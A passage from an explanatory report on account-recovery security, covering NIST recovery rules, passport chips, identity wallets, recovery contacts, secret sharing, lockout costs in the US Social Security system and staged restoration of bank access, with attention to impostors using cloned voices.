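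Microsoft warns that matching names alone may not be enough for high-risk accounts. An employer can add its own check, for example against staff records. A date of birth or a photograph from Daniel's first day would make the link much stronger. For accounts such as a chief executive's or finance controller's, Microsoft suggests employers might require an in-person check or a remote one that involves a person.

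Microsoft also estimates that 1% to 3% of users need account recovery each month. For Daniel's employer, with 20,000 staff, that means 200 to 600 people. Anyone whose name doesn't match goes back to the employer's normal help-desk process. An impostor can use that process too, so the new system protects the company only if the help desk is at least as strict.

### Reading the passport's chip

A signature is worth more when it comes from the authority that issued the document. Most passports now contain a chip with the holder's details and portrait, which the issuing country has signed. Ruth can read hers with her sister's phone:

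1. The camera reads the printed lines at the bottom of the photo page, which the phone uses to unlock the chip.
2. The chip sends the details, the portrait and the signature.
3. The bank checks the signature against the country's public key. If anyone has changed the name or the portrait, the check fails.
4. On many passports, the chip also answers a fresh challenge with a secret key that never leaves it, so a copy of its data on another chip doesn't work.

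An impostor can no longer forge a document with his own photograph, since he would need the country's signing key. A scan of Ruth's passport from a hacked hotel database won't help him if the bank requires the challenge in step 4. He needs the passport itself, and a criminal working from another country can't steal thousands of those. Temoshok and colleagues therefore exempt evidence with built-in cryptography from the limits they set for software that judges images of documents.

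The chip can't show who is holding the passport, so the bank still has to compare the portrait with a live face. Someone who has stolen the passport, perhaps a partner or flatmate, may pass if they can also fake Ruth's face. But the attacker now has to do both, and AI helps only with faking the face.

### At a counter

Injection is impossible if Ruth walks into a branch, because the employee looks at her directly or uses the bank's own camera. A mask that fools a phone will rarely fool someone standing a metre away, and Temoshok and colleagues require staff to check for masks.

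However, staff are not especially good at comparing faces. David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in 2014 and found that they accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. The impostors resembled the people in the photographs, as real impostors would try to, but that error rate is far above that of good software. Temoshok and colleagues require services to train the staff who compare faces, retest them every year, and have controls against employees who collude with impostors.

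The counter is safer mainly because an impostor has to travel there, show his face to a camera and risk arrest if he fails, and he can't make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon. A bank can combine both methods by having software compare the customer's face with the portrait on the document's chip while an employee watches.

### Identity wallets, and what happens when the phone is gone

A digital identity wallet is an app that holds signed credentials, such as a driving licence, together with a secret key on the phone. To prove who she is, Ruth unlocks the wallet with her fingerprint or PIN and approves a request. The wallet then sends the bank a signed statement, so nobody has to judge a picture. The statement is addressed to that bank alone, so a fake site can't pass it on. Temoshok and colleagues count a wallet on the user's own device as two-factor authentication, but not one that runs in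 the cloud, because its owner reaches it through an ordinary online login.

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Italy has let people keep a driving licence and health card in its public-services app since late 2024, while Germany planned to open its wallet to the public in January 2027. Banks don't have to accept the wallets until about a year after the deadline, and support elsewhere is patchy. Microsoft mentions only its own type of credential when asked whether its account recovery accepts EU wallets, mobile driving licences or electronic identity cards.

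A wallet would let Ruth recover her bank account only if she still had it, and hers would have been on the phone she left on the train. The secret key would have been on that phone too, so she couldn't just copy the old credentials to a new phone. The authority would have to cancel them and issue new ones, which means deciding again whether the applicant is Ruth.

If the provider of a digital identity wallet issues it on the basis of a photographed document and a selfie, the wallet is no more secure than those checks, however good its cryptography. An impostor who passes them could have another person's wallet issued to his own phone and then satisfy every bank that trusts it. If the provider restores the wallet from a cloud backup, its security depends on the recovery process for the cloud account.

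A better way is for Ruth to hold a chip-bearing identity card against the new phone and enter the card's PIN. An impostor would need both the card and the PIN, and imitating her face or voice wouldn't help. But people forget PINs they seldom use. Germany used to post new ones to cardholders, but the government stopped doing so at the end of 2023 because of the cost.

If Ruth had left her handbag on the train with the phone inside, the card would be gone as well. She would have to apply for a replacement at a government office, where an official can compare her with the photograph from her last application. Because that photograph was already on file, an impostor could not supply it on the day. The security of her wallet, and of any bank account she recovers with it, would then depend on how carefully that office checks her.

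## Recovery that does not depend on how a person looks or sounds

Ruth could have prepared for losing her phone by keeping a spare key in a drawer at home or arranging for a friend to confirm her request. The bank would then not have needed to judge her voice, her face or her knowledge of a recent payment. An impostor would have had to get hold of the key or deceive the friend. AI can help a lot with deceiving the friend but gives little help with getting the key.

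### What NIST accepts at each level

Temoshok and colleagues recognise four classes of recovery:

- Saved recovery code: a long random code that the user receives at enrolment and keeps offline, usually on paper.
- Issued recovery code: a shorter code that the service sends at the time of recovery to an email address, phone number or postal address on the account.
- Recovery contact: a trusted person, chosen in advance, who receives a code and passes it on to the user.
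- Repeated identity proofing: the service repeats the checks it made when the person enrolled, such as those on a document and a face.

A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, which gives about 18 billion billion possible values. The service replaces the code after each use and stores only a scrambled version, so a thief who copies its database can't read the code. An issued code needs only six digits, but it expires after 10 minutes if sent by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States. Codes sent to recovery contacts can last up to 24 hours longer, to give the contacts time to pass them on.

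NIST grades logins by assurance level, and the level of an account's normal login determines how much proof recovery requires. Level 1 needs one kind of proof and level 2 needs two. Level 3 also needs a key that can't leave its device, which excludes passkeys that sync through a cloud account.

| Strongest login on the account | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | One code: saved, issued or from a contact |
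| Level 2 | Two codes from different classes, or one code plus a working authenticator such as a password, or repeated identity proofing |
| Level 3, ordinary identity proofing | The same as level 2 |
| Level 3, highest identity proofing | A match with the biometric that staff recorded in person at enrolment |

Recovery can therefore be weaker than login for most level 3 accounts. An impostor who passes a repeated document and face check can replace a hardware key without any code, even though NIST considers all remote proofing vulnerable to injected video. A service can avoid this and still follow the standard, because NIST requires it to support only one of the four classes of recovery method and recommends repeated proofing but does not require it.

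The two-code rule requires codes from different classes, but both can still end up in the same place. If Ruth photographs her saved code, the photograph and the texted code are both on her phone.

### A spare passkey

If Ruth has registered a spare security key, she can lose her phone without needing account recovery. She logs in with the spare, removes the lost passkey and adds a new one. She doesn't have to convince anyone of her identity, so even a perfect copy of her face and voice wouldn't help an impostor, who would need the key itself and its PIN.

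The spare won't help Ruth if it is in the handbag she leaves on the train, or if she never registered it with the service she needs. Kunke and colleagues suggest using something people already own. German identity cards can act as a security key and have a PIN, and every citizen over 16 must have an identity document. When they wrote in 2021, however, the cards needed special software. A phone and a laptop that synchronise their passkeys through one cloud account are not independent spares, because an impostor who takes over that account may get the passkeys on both.

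The more common danger is that an impostor adds a spare authenticator of their own. Under Temoshok and colleagues' rules, a user who adds an authenticator must first log in at the highest level the account supports or the highest level at which the new authenticator will work, whichever is lower. So a stolen password alone is not enough to add a passkey to an account with two-factor authentication.

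The rule, however, compares only levels, not how easily an impostor could phish each method. A password with a texted code reaches level 2, as does a synchronised passkey. An impostor who phishes the password and code could therefore add his own passkey and keep access after Ruth changes her password. Yadav and Seamons' stricter advice, to require an existing key before adding another, would prevent this.

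When a user adds a passkey on a different device, the service also creates a one-time code on one device, which she enters on the other. Temoshok and colleagues limit this code to ten minutes and forbid sending it by email. They warn that an attacker could trick the user into entering the attacker's code or revealing her own. They consider it safer to scan a QR code from a trusted source, such as a page where the user has already logged in, because the QR code usually contains the service's real address. An AI caller could guide a customer through every step of adding the impostor's device, so the screen should say that she is giving another device access to her account.

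### A code on paper

A saved code also works without anyone judging how Ruth looks or sounds, and an impostor has no realistic chance of guessing it. But because the code is only text, Ruth can mistakenly type it into a fake site or read it out to a caller, which she can't do with a passkey.

The bank can make that mistake less likely because Ruth should need the code only once every few years. It can print on the sheet that no employee will ever ask for the code, and give phone agents no way to accept it. If a customer still reads the code to a caller, the impostor can't use it through an agent, only on the website, where the bank can require another proof.

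People also lose the sheet or store it badly. Apple, which offers a similar recovery key, warns against relying on a copy in an app that the user can't open without the account. It suggests keeping a printed copy in a safe place and says users can also give one to a trusted relative. The relative's copy protects against a house fire, but it also gives an impostor a second person to phone for the code.

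Ruth could instead split the code in half and give her sister one part. To misuse it, her sister would have to guess the other 32 bits from about 4.3 billion possibilities, which is hopeless if the bank allows only 100 tries. But losing either half would lock Ruth out. Secret sharing, described below, avoids that problem.

### Friends who vouch

*Fourth-Factor Authentication* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2006) proposed adding "somebody you know" to the usual proofs of identity. The system was for employees who log in with a PIN and a small device that shows a new number every minute. If Alice forgets her device, she contacts Harry, a colleague in the same group. Harry logs in with his own device, gets a temporary code and gives it to her. She enters it with her PIN and sets a temporary password.

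Brainard and colleagues worried that helpers would respond to emails from impostors, so their design asks the helper how the person seeking help made contact and refuses the request if the answer is "e-mail" or "other". They thought it safest to require a phone call or a meeting. That was sensible in 2006, when few people could imitate a colleague's voice on the phone. Voice cloning has since removed much of a call's security advantage over email.

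Their system also requires Alice's PIN, so deceiving Harry is not enough. This matters because an impostor who takes over Harry's account could vouch for himself as Alice, then use her account to vouch for himself as someone else. Brainard and colleagues call this "spidering". They suggest requiring two helpers, preventing users who have just logged in through a helper from vouching for others, and sending users a record of activity in their name.

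In *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, Schechter, Egelman and Reeder (2009) tested a version for ordinary consumers, built to look like part of Microsoft's login system. Users had named four friends or relatives and needed codes from three of them to recover an account. Each helper had to explain why she was requesting a code, read warnings about fraud, and sign a pledge by typing her name. After the first code, the system emailed the other helpers and encouraged them to call the account holder, who could log in and stop the recovery.

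Of the 43 people invited, 19 tried to contact their helpers and 17 completed the recovery. Of the two who failed, one had entered the wrong email addresses for her helpers. The other had asked for codes by text message, and two helpers refused because the system had told them to refuse text requests. Of the 18 people who got at least two codes, 13 had needed a reminder of which helpers they had chosen.

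Schechter and colleagues also tried to trick the helpers. Emails sent in the account holder's name from new addresses mostly failed. Phone calls from a close friend or relative of the account holder were more dangerous, and the researchers concluded that the system needed stronger protection against highly personalised calls. Those callers used their own voices and claimed to be helping. An impostor with a cloned voice could pose as the account holder and make the kind of request the helpers were supposed to accept.

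### From one deceived friend to thousands of accounts

People forget who their helpers are, so a usable system has to remind them, and an impostor who starts a recovery may see the same list. *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications* (Gong and Wang, 2014) describes a feature, since withdrawn, in which Facebook showed users the names of their other helpers once they correctly named one.

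Gong and Wang used data from Flickr, Google+ and Twitter to simulate an attacker who knows everyone's helpers. Each user has five helpers and needs three codes to recover an account. The attacker starts with 1,000 stolen accounts and uses them to collect codes for the owners' friends. When he lacks a code, he sends the helper a fake message, which Gong and Wang assumed works 5% of the time, based on the Microsoft trial. In one of the worst cases, the attacker ended up with about 190,000 accounts on Flickr, 660,000 on Google+ and 3.76 million on Twitter.

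These figures assume that everyone with at least ten friends uses the system and that no owner takes an account back. In the worst cases, the attacker also starts with the accounts of people who serve as helpers for many others. Limiting how many people each user could help cut the Twitter total by a factor of 53. Requiring four codes out of five, instead of three, cut losses roughly tenfold.

The most relevant result for voice cloning concerns the assumed 5%. The number of stolen accounts rose sharply when each fake request had about a 20% chance of success, and above about 30% the attacker took almost every account that used the system. A simple calculation shows why. If an impostor starts with no stolen accounts and deceives each of five helpers independently, his chance of getting enough codes in one round is:

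| Chance of deceiving each helper | Three codes needed | Four codes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.67% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 3.1% |

The attacker in the simulation makes ten rounds of attempts. If each helper had a 30% chance of being fooled, ten independent rounds would take 83% of accounts, even if the attacker couldn't use stolen accounts to take others. The 5% figure comes from impersonal emails sent in 2008. How often a cloned voice would deceive a close friend is unknown, but listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues took a clone for the same speaker about 80% of the time, so 30% seems easily achievable. A service can limit the damage by allowing only a few recovery requests per account, which would stop most of the ten rounds.

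### Recovery contacts today

Apple lets users name recovery contacts, who can't open the account but can get a code for it. The code lets the user reset a forgotten password and can also restore access to end-to-end encrypted data, which Apple can't read. According to an earlier Apple guide, *Help a friend or family member as their account recovery contact*, the locked-out person first confirms account details and then reaches the contact by phone or in person. Google added recovery contacts in October 2025. In its version, the locked-out person tells the contact a number, and the contact picks the matching one on their own device.

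*Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo* (Mishra, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's scheme as needing one contact out of five. An impostor therefore has to deceive only one of them, though he also needs the account details. Under the earlier Apple guide, contacts should give the code only to the friend directly and refuse anyone else who asks. A contact who mistakes a cloned voice for her friend's would give the impostor the code and think she was following this instruction.

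The friend can't check by calling Ruth back while Ruth's phone is on a train. If Ruth says she is at her sister's, the friend can ring the sister on a number she already has. The friend can also ask about something only she and Ruth would know, as the Ferrari executive did, or ask for a word they agreed on in advance.

Meeting in person is better still. Apple's *Get a recovery code for a friend or family member* describes an option in which the contact holds her iPhone over the other person's. A remote caller can't do that, however well he imitates her friend. But the contact can also get a code on her own computer, so a caller who claims to be far away can ask her to read it out, which is another downgrade. Requiring the two phones to be held together would prevent this, but would exclude people whose friends live abroad.

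### Splitting a secret among several people

Some accounts have no company that can reset a login. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money, and nobody can replace the key if the owner loses it. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented in 1979, lets the owner divide the key among several people so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it.

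Suppose the secret is 7 and Ruth wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. She picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Her sister gets the point (1, 10), her brother (2, 13) and a friend (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point doesn't reveal the secret, since lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, she would use a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single person's point, called a share, gives no information about the secret.

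An impostor therefore can't get the key by deceiving one holder, and Ruth can lose one share without losing the key. But the scheme doesn't help her brother decide whether the caller is Ruth. Unlike expiring codes, shares also stay valid, so an impostor who tricks him out of his share this year can keep it and try the sister next year. Ruth has to create a new key and new shares whenever she suspects that someone has obtained one.

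*SoK*, a 2026 survey of 77 key-recovery systems (not the review of web logins with the same abbreviation), reports that many designs neglect this step. In 46 of the 77, recovery returns the same secret or an equivalent one, and many of the papers don't specify whether the owner should then change it. Many designs also cover loss in detail but give less attention to theft, malware, dishonest helpers and coercion, which came up in only eight designs.

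The survey's list of threats includes helpers who cheat and helpers under pressure. It mentions social engineering as a risk, but has no separate category for an honest helper who believes a convincing impostor. Most of the 77 systems concern cryptocurrency wallets, so the counts are weak evidence about banks.

Only three of the 77 papers included a study with users. In one, 18 people each gave physical shares to five confidants and later had to collect three of the shares. The method worked, but collecting them could take days or weeks. The participants were students, and nobody was trying to steal their shares.

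### Hiding the helpers among decoys

An impostor can't easily deceive Ruth's helpers if he doesn't know who they are. Mishra and colleagues built a prototype called Apollo that hides them. Ruth's phone sends data to everyone in her address book. Her chosen helpers get shares of her key, and everyone else gets random data that looks the same, so even the helpers can't tell which they have. If Ruth loses her phone, she gets back in touch with people as she normally would, and her new phone collects their data and tries combinations until it rebuilds the key. She doesn't have to remember who her helpers are, or even that she set up recovery.

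Trying every combination of shares would normally take too long. If she needs ten shares and has reconnected with 30 people, there are about 30 million groups of ten to test, and the phone has no record that ten is the right number. Apollo therefore splits the key into several parts and shares each part separately, so that any three shares of a part are enough to rebuild it. With 30 people holding two shares each, the phone has to test 34,220 groups of three. In the prototype, the search after the thirtieth contact took 0.12 seconds, compared with more than 25 hours for the simpler method.

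The drawback is that Ruth needs to reach more people. If 20 of her 150 contacts are helpers and she needs ten of them, she has to reach only ten people when she remembers all 20. Mishra and colleagues expect her to need about 30 people if she remembers 40% of her helpers, and 71 if she remembers none. Someone who needs to pay rent on Friday doesn't have time to reach that many people, so the scheme suits long-term storage better than a bank account.

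In their simulations, an attacker who knew 30% of the helpers and could get data from half the people he approached rebuilt the key less than 0.1% of the time. Against a scheme that needs three of five helpers, he succeeded more than 7% of the time. These results depend heavily on the assumption that each person he approaches has a 5% chance of reporting him. If he never gets caught, the success rate rises to about 30%.

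That assumption may be too generous for AI callers. Software could phone all 150 contacts in Ruth's voice within an hour, before any of them talked to each other. A report would stop it only if it quickly reached the other contacts. Apollo also assumes that Ruth proves her identity to each person she reconnects with, for example in person, or by phone with another friend's help. That assumption fails if a contact relies on the sound of her voice. Mishra and colleagues chose the percentages themselves and say that only a study with users could confirm them.

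### Two proofs out of three

A service can also combine different methods, as NIST does when it asks for two codes. Suppose Ruth's bank accepts three proofs for recovery: a spare passkey, a printed code and a recovery contact. Ruth has a 90% chance of being able to produce each one, and an impostor has a 10% chance of obtaining each. If the proofs are independent and the bank requires any two, the impostor has a 2.7% chance of obtaining exactly two (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and a 0.1% chance of obtaining all three, for a total of 2.8%.

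The right half of the table shows what happens if two of the proofs are always compromised together, for example because Ruth stores both on one phone.

| Proofs required | Impostor gets in | Owner locked out | Impostor gets in, two linked | Owner locked out, two linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1% | 19% |

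Requiring two of three proofs is a good compromise when the proofs are independent. If two of them depend on the same phone, an impostor who gets the phone can pass, and an owner who loses it cannot. Both failure rates are then the same as for a single proof, so the third adds nothing. Banks should therefore ask where customers keep their proofs as well as how many they have.

In the same calculation, if voice cloning raises the chance of deceiving the recovery contact from 10% to 50%, an impostor passes two of three independent proofs 10% of the time instead of 2.8%. If two of the three proofs come from friends who would each believe the clone half the time, he passes 30% of the time. If the bank uses no more than one proof that depends on recognising Ruth, he still needs an object or a code even with a perfect clone, and his chance of passing is at most 19%.

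### Waiting, warning and cancelling

A waiting period before recovery takes effect helps with almost every method, because it gives people time to discover the deception. The friend who gave a code to a cloned voice on Monday may speak to the real Ruth on Tuesday. Some cryptocurrency wallets already have such a delay. According to *SoK*, a majority of the helpers for Argent's wallet must approve a recovery, which then takes 48 hours. In another wallet, Safe, someone the owner has authorised can propose a change of control, and the current key holders can cancel it during the delay.

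NIST requires services to warn users about account recoveries but sets no minimum wait before access is restored. A service must let each user register at least two notification addresses, and must send notice of a recovery to every address on file except postal ones. It must also send a letter if the user has registered only a postal address, if the account's login reaches level 3, or if the only other address is the one that received the recovery code. Without that last rule, an impostor who controls Ruth's mailbox would receive both the code and the only warning. But a letter takes days, so it arrives long after the impostor has got in unless the service imposes a waiting period. NIST also lets a user who has logged in with two factors change the notification addresses, so a service should keep warning the old ones for some time after a change.

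An impostor can also undermine the warning. He can flood Ruth's inbox so that she misses it, or phone her first, posing as the bank, and tell her to ignore an alert that he says is part of a test. He can send a fake alert. NIST requires each notice to include contact details for a user who didn't make the request, and a convincing fake can list a number answered by an AI voice agent. A real alert is safer if it tells Ruth to open the bank's app or call the number on her card.

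An impostor can also wear Ruth down with repeated requests. If she misses one alert in 20, and he starts a new recovery each time she cancels the last, he has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 requests. Each cancelled request should therefore make the next one harder to complete, for instance by requiring another proof.

Cancelling a recovery needs less proof than completing one, because a wrong cancellation causes a delay, while a wrong recovery can lose the user their account. NIST reasons similarly about lost authenticators. It recommends letting users report a loss with a single remaining authenticator, and considers it usually worse to leave a stolen one active than to disable one by mistake.

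But easy cancellation also helps a thief. Safe's rule protects an owner who still has her key, but a thief who has stolen it can cancel her attempts to take the wallet back. A thief with Ruth's unlocked phone could cancel her bank recovery in the same way. If the bank receives a request and an objection that both come with some proof, one of the two people is probably an impostor, but the bank doesn't know which. It can then stop all changes to the login, block large payments, and ask whoever claims to be Ruth to come to a branch.

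## Who is locked out when recovery gets stricter

A bank that asks two rival claimants to come to a branch assumes that the real customer can get there. Ruth could, but many people can't. Alaska has three Social Security offices, and some communities have no road to any of them, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a Washington research institute. The genuine users a stricter check turns away tend to be those with the least proof of who they are.

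### What people lack when they fail

Each recovery route depends on something the customer must still have. A spare passkey requires a second device, a document check requires a current licence or passport, a code requires a phone number or address that hasn't changed, and a recovery contact has to be someone who will answer. The institute cites figures showing that 13% of Americans aged 70 and over have no driving licence, and that about 6 million older people live more than a 45-mile trip from their Social Security office.

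People often have several of these gaps at once. Someone who has just become homeless may lose her phone, papers and address in the same week, so she may be unable to use any of the three recovery routes a service offers.

Stricter recovery can also lock out someone who has left a partner. Suppose a woman moves out and leaves behind her passport and an old tablet that is still registered with her bank. Her ex knows her date of birth, her first school and probably the tablet's PIN. Security questions would let him in, and a stricter rule based on registered devices and documents would favour him over her. If the bank sends its warnings to the tablet, he can also cancel her attempt to recover the account. She needs a check based on something he doesn't have, such as a branch employee comparing her face with a photograph on file, and a way to remove every old device at once.

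### How often people lose an account for good

Large providers don't publish how many users they shut out permanently. *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 281 users of Tuta, an email service that encrypts mailboxes so that its staff can't read or restore them. Users who forget their password need a saved recovery code. Of the 29 who had tried to recover an account, 20 succeeded and seven lost it, including two whose code didn't work. The survey probably missed many other locked-out users, because the invitation went out in a newsletter to Tuta mailboxes.

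Of the 229 users who knew about the code, 80 either wrongly believed that support staff could help someone who had lost both password and code, or weren't sure whether they could. Only 34 had a second copy or a second way of storing it.

Researchers led by Amft permanently lost 30 of their 71 test accounts on ordinary websites. Much of the risk comes from relying on a phone. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter examined 50 major websites in 2024 and found that 33 offered two-factor authentication. At 21 of the 33, the user needed something normally kept on a phone, such as an app code or a passkey. At 23, anyone who could use the phone needed nothing else.

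### Whether fear of lockout keeps people off stronger logins

Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) note in *Adventures in Recovery Land* that earlier research lists fear of losing the second factor as a major reason people resist two-factor authentication. Participants in *FIDO2 the Rescue?* (2023) named account recovery among their objections to passwordless login. For the median account type, 17.6% thought they were unlikely to adopt it, though they had other objections too.

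*SoK*, the 2024 review of web logins, reports the same worry in several studies, but the participants in those studies saw designs in which losing every device meant losing the account. Passkeys that sync through the cloud have reduced that risk. Three-quarters of the people in the FIDO Alliance's 2026 survey had enabled at least one passkey, but most services keep the password as well, so users give up nothing by trying one. These findings don't show how many people would refuse a passkey if it were their only way to log in.

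### Three questions in New Zealand

Strict telephone checks can also lock out a customer who has lost nothing. One example is the New Zealand customer mentioned earlier, whom the Banking Ombudsman Scheme calls Georgia. Her bank's procedure allowed one mistake in four questions. Georgia, an older woman calling about her statements, missed two of the first three, so she had already failed.

One question was when she had opened a particular account. The ombudsman thought that most long-standing customers would be unable to answer it, but that the other questions were easy. An impostor with her stolen records might have known the date. Staff could not change the questions or use their judgement. This protects the bank against persuasive impostors, but nobody can correct for a bad question.

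Georgia complained that the call had made her feel like a scammer and that she had lost online banking as a result. The ombudsman found that she had not lost it and did not uphold the complaint, because banks have to verify callers, but suggested that the bank review its questions with older and disabled customers in mind.

### Social Security restricts the telephone

In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that callers could no longer claim benefits or change their bank details by answering identity questions. They would have to log in online or visit an office. The agency relied on the 40% figure mentioned earlier, which Fortune (2025) explained was a share of direct-deposit fraud, not of all calls.

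The agency soon retreated on benefit claims, and from 14 April it accepted all of them by phone but held each for up to three business days while software checked for signs of fraud. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the software found two claims out of more than 110,000 that were probably fraudulent. In a May memo, which the Social Security Administration (2025) later released, the head of operations put the number at zero. He wrote that the hold had cut offices' ability to process retirement claims on time by 25%, and the agency ended the hold that month.

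In July the Social Security Administration filed a plan to require callers to get a one-time PIN online before making routine changes. It expected this to send 3.4 million more people to its offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025). After groups for older people protested, the agency said the PIN had always been optional. Its offices had 13% fewer staff in June than the previous October, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

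By 2026 the stricter check covered only changes of bank details. The Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes how an agent calls the customer back, and the customer logs in to her online account, generates an eight-digit PIN and reads it out. Someone posing as the agency could ask her for the same PIN, so the procedure has the same weakness as texted codes.

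Someone who can neither use the PIN nor reach an office can claim "dire need". If a manager agrees, the agent goes back to the old questions. An impostor can make the same claim, so the security of this exception depends on the manager.

### Comparing the thefts with the trips

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025) examined changes to bank details made by staff on the national phone line in the last three months of 2023. It estimated that unauthorised changes had diverted $2.2 million from 1,197 people. In one case, the caller also changed the victim's postal address from Nebraska to North Carolina, so the agency sent its warning letter to the wrong state.

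Staff on that line changed bank details for about 75,000 people in October 2024. If thefts continued at the 2023 rate of about 400 a month, roughly one change in 190 was a theft. That is nearly 300 times the rate of probable fraud the software found among phone claims, although it may have missed some. The agency originally planned to require the same check for phone claims and bank detail changes.

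Multiplying the auditors' figure by four gives about 4,800 victims and $8.9 million stolen a year, which can be compared with the annual cost of prevention. The institute reports that the agency first expected its bank-details rule to cause 1.9 million extra office visits a year. Those visits would take 2.4 million hours, based on the institute's estimate of a 45-minute round trip and the agency's estimates of a 23-minute wait and eight minutes at the counter. At the $23.47 an hour the agency uses to value people's time, they would cost about $56 million, more than six times the amount stolen.

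The amount stolen could be higher, because the auditors counted only people who had reported a missing payment and then changed their details again. The agency's acting commissioner put all direct-deposit fraud at over $100 million a year, and 40% of that would be $40 million. But closing the phone route wouldn't prevent all of it, because thieves could move to the website or an office, where most of this fraud already happens, according to the agency's figures.

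The agency told Nextgov/FCW that its new checks on bank-detail changes had saved $19.9 million by May 2025. The checks had flagged over 20,000 people in four weeks, and up to 72% of them didn't try again. Dividing the savings among those roughly 14,400 people gives about $1,380 each, close to one monthly benefit. The agency therefore seems to have counted almost everyone who gave up as a thief. Some were probably pensioners who couldn't manage the new procedure.

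In its 2026 estimates, the Social Security Administration expects about 529,000 people a year to use the PIN successfully, 26,000 to fail, and 2.08 million to drop out and use another method, such as the website, their bank or an office. It values the time all of them spend at $28.5 million, not counting travel. The agency's *Supporting Statement for my Social Security* concedes that frustration may make some people abandon the change entirely, but the estimates don't include them.

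### Who pays for each mistake

Payment law makes banks pay for many thefts, but it rarely makes them pay for a lockout.

| | Impostor moves the money | Customer is tricked into sending it | Owner can't get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Bank refunds all but £35 at most, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent | Banks refund most domestic transfers, up to £85,000 | No fixed payment, but an ombudsman can award compensation |
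| EU | Same rule, with a €50 limit | Usually the customer's loss | No fixed payment |
| US | Customer bears up to $50 if she reports a stolen card or code within two business days, more if she is late | Usually the customer's loss | Bank may owe damages if it fails to make a properly instructed payment |

In the UK and EU, if a bank fails to require two kinds of proof where the law demands them, a customer who has not acted fraudulently owes nothing. A bank that waives the second proof for a customer who is locked out therefore takes on the risk. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks should also refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but that rule doesn't apply yet.

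The American rule on missed payments does little for someone who failed an identity check, because the bank can argue that it never received a proper instruction. British and EU banks must lift a security block once the reason for it has gone. Since October 2024, a British bank that delays a payment to investigate suspected fraud has had to cover the customer's resulting late fees and interest. Few rules make banks compensate customers for the effects of their caution, and this one doesn't cover a customer who simply can't log in.

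Other rules require access but don't put a monetary value on losing it. The UK's financial regulator expects banks to offer ways to authenticate without a mobile phone, and since June 2025 EU law has required accessible identification methods for new consumer banking services.

Outside banking, companies have less incentive to avoid either letting impostors in or locking real users out. A free email provider seldom has to compensate a user for either mistake, so it has reason to choose whichever recovery process is cheapest to run. Clorox is suing its help-desk contractor over passwords given to impostors, but an employee who loses an afternoon waiting for a reset has no similar legal recourse.

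Social Security replaces stolen payments, but not always quickly. In the auditors' sample, 19 of 82 victims, two of whom had died, had still not received their money in April 2025, more than a year after the thefts.

### Strictness or leniency

That delay supports the argument for stricter recovery. A genuine customer who fails a check can usually try again the next day, but a theft victim may wait a year for her money, and a refund can't undo a stranger having read her email.

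Past fraud figures also come from a time when thieves mostly had to make their own calls. The auditors listened to 225 calls from October 2024 and found that staff had not properly verified 77 of the callers. They found no sign of theft in those 77 cases, which suggests that few thieves were exploiting the weak checks. AI that can hold a conversation reduces the effort each attempt takes. If losses from theft by phone rose a little more than sixfold, they would match the estimated cost of the office visits.

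The argument for leniency is that lockouts already affect far more people than lost payments did. On the figures above, more than 400 people a year drop out of the PIN process for every person who used to lose a payment. Some of them need the change urgently because their old bank account has closed and they have rent to pay. People who can't pass a check may also give their password to a relative or pay a stranger who promises to recover the account, and both create new risks.

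Which argument is stronger depends on the request. An impostor who files a false benefit claim must pass a review before any money moves, but one who changes bank details can divert the next payment. After four months of reversals, Social Security sensibly settled on questions for most calls and a stronger check for changes to bank details. A bank could let a caller block a lost card after two easy questions, since an impostor gains almost nothing by blocking it.

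### Giving access back in stages

Recovery usually restores full access at once, but a bank could restore it in steps. Suppose Ruth has $20,000 in her account, and an impostor has a 5% chance of getting through the help desk. If the bank restores full access immediately, it loses $1,000 per attempt on average. The two-day hold and warning described earlier would cut the impostor's chance to 1% and the average loss to $200, but Ruth couldn't use the money in her account during the hold.

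The bank could instead release $200 on the first evening and the rest after the wait. An impostor would get the $200 in 5% of attempts and the other $19,800 in 1%, for an average loss of $208 per attempt. That is $8 more than if the bank held all the money until after the wait, but it lets Ruth buy food and a train ticket home.

The bank should hold back information as well as money. Even read-only access could help an impostor, because a list of recent payments would help them answer the next set of questions. Ruth can spend $200 without seeing her statements. Changes to her phone number, email address and passkeys should come last, because they determine who receives later warnings.

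Staged access also lets a bank accept weaker evidence from people who have nothing better. A customer in a shelter might receive a small weekly allowance while she waits for a replacement identity document, if a caseworker the bank can contact independently vouches for her. Staff can also travel to people who live far from an office. Social Security has sent mobile teams to remote parts of Alaska, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026).

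Restoring access in stages works less well for email, because an impostor mostly wants to read messages. Hiding old mail for a few days wouldn't stop him from requesting reset links for the owner's other accounts and reading them as they arrive. The provider would have to withhold those messages too, and it can't reliably recognise them all.
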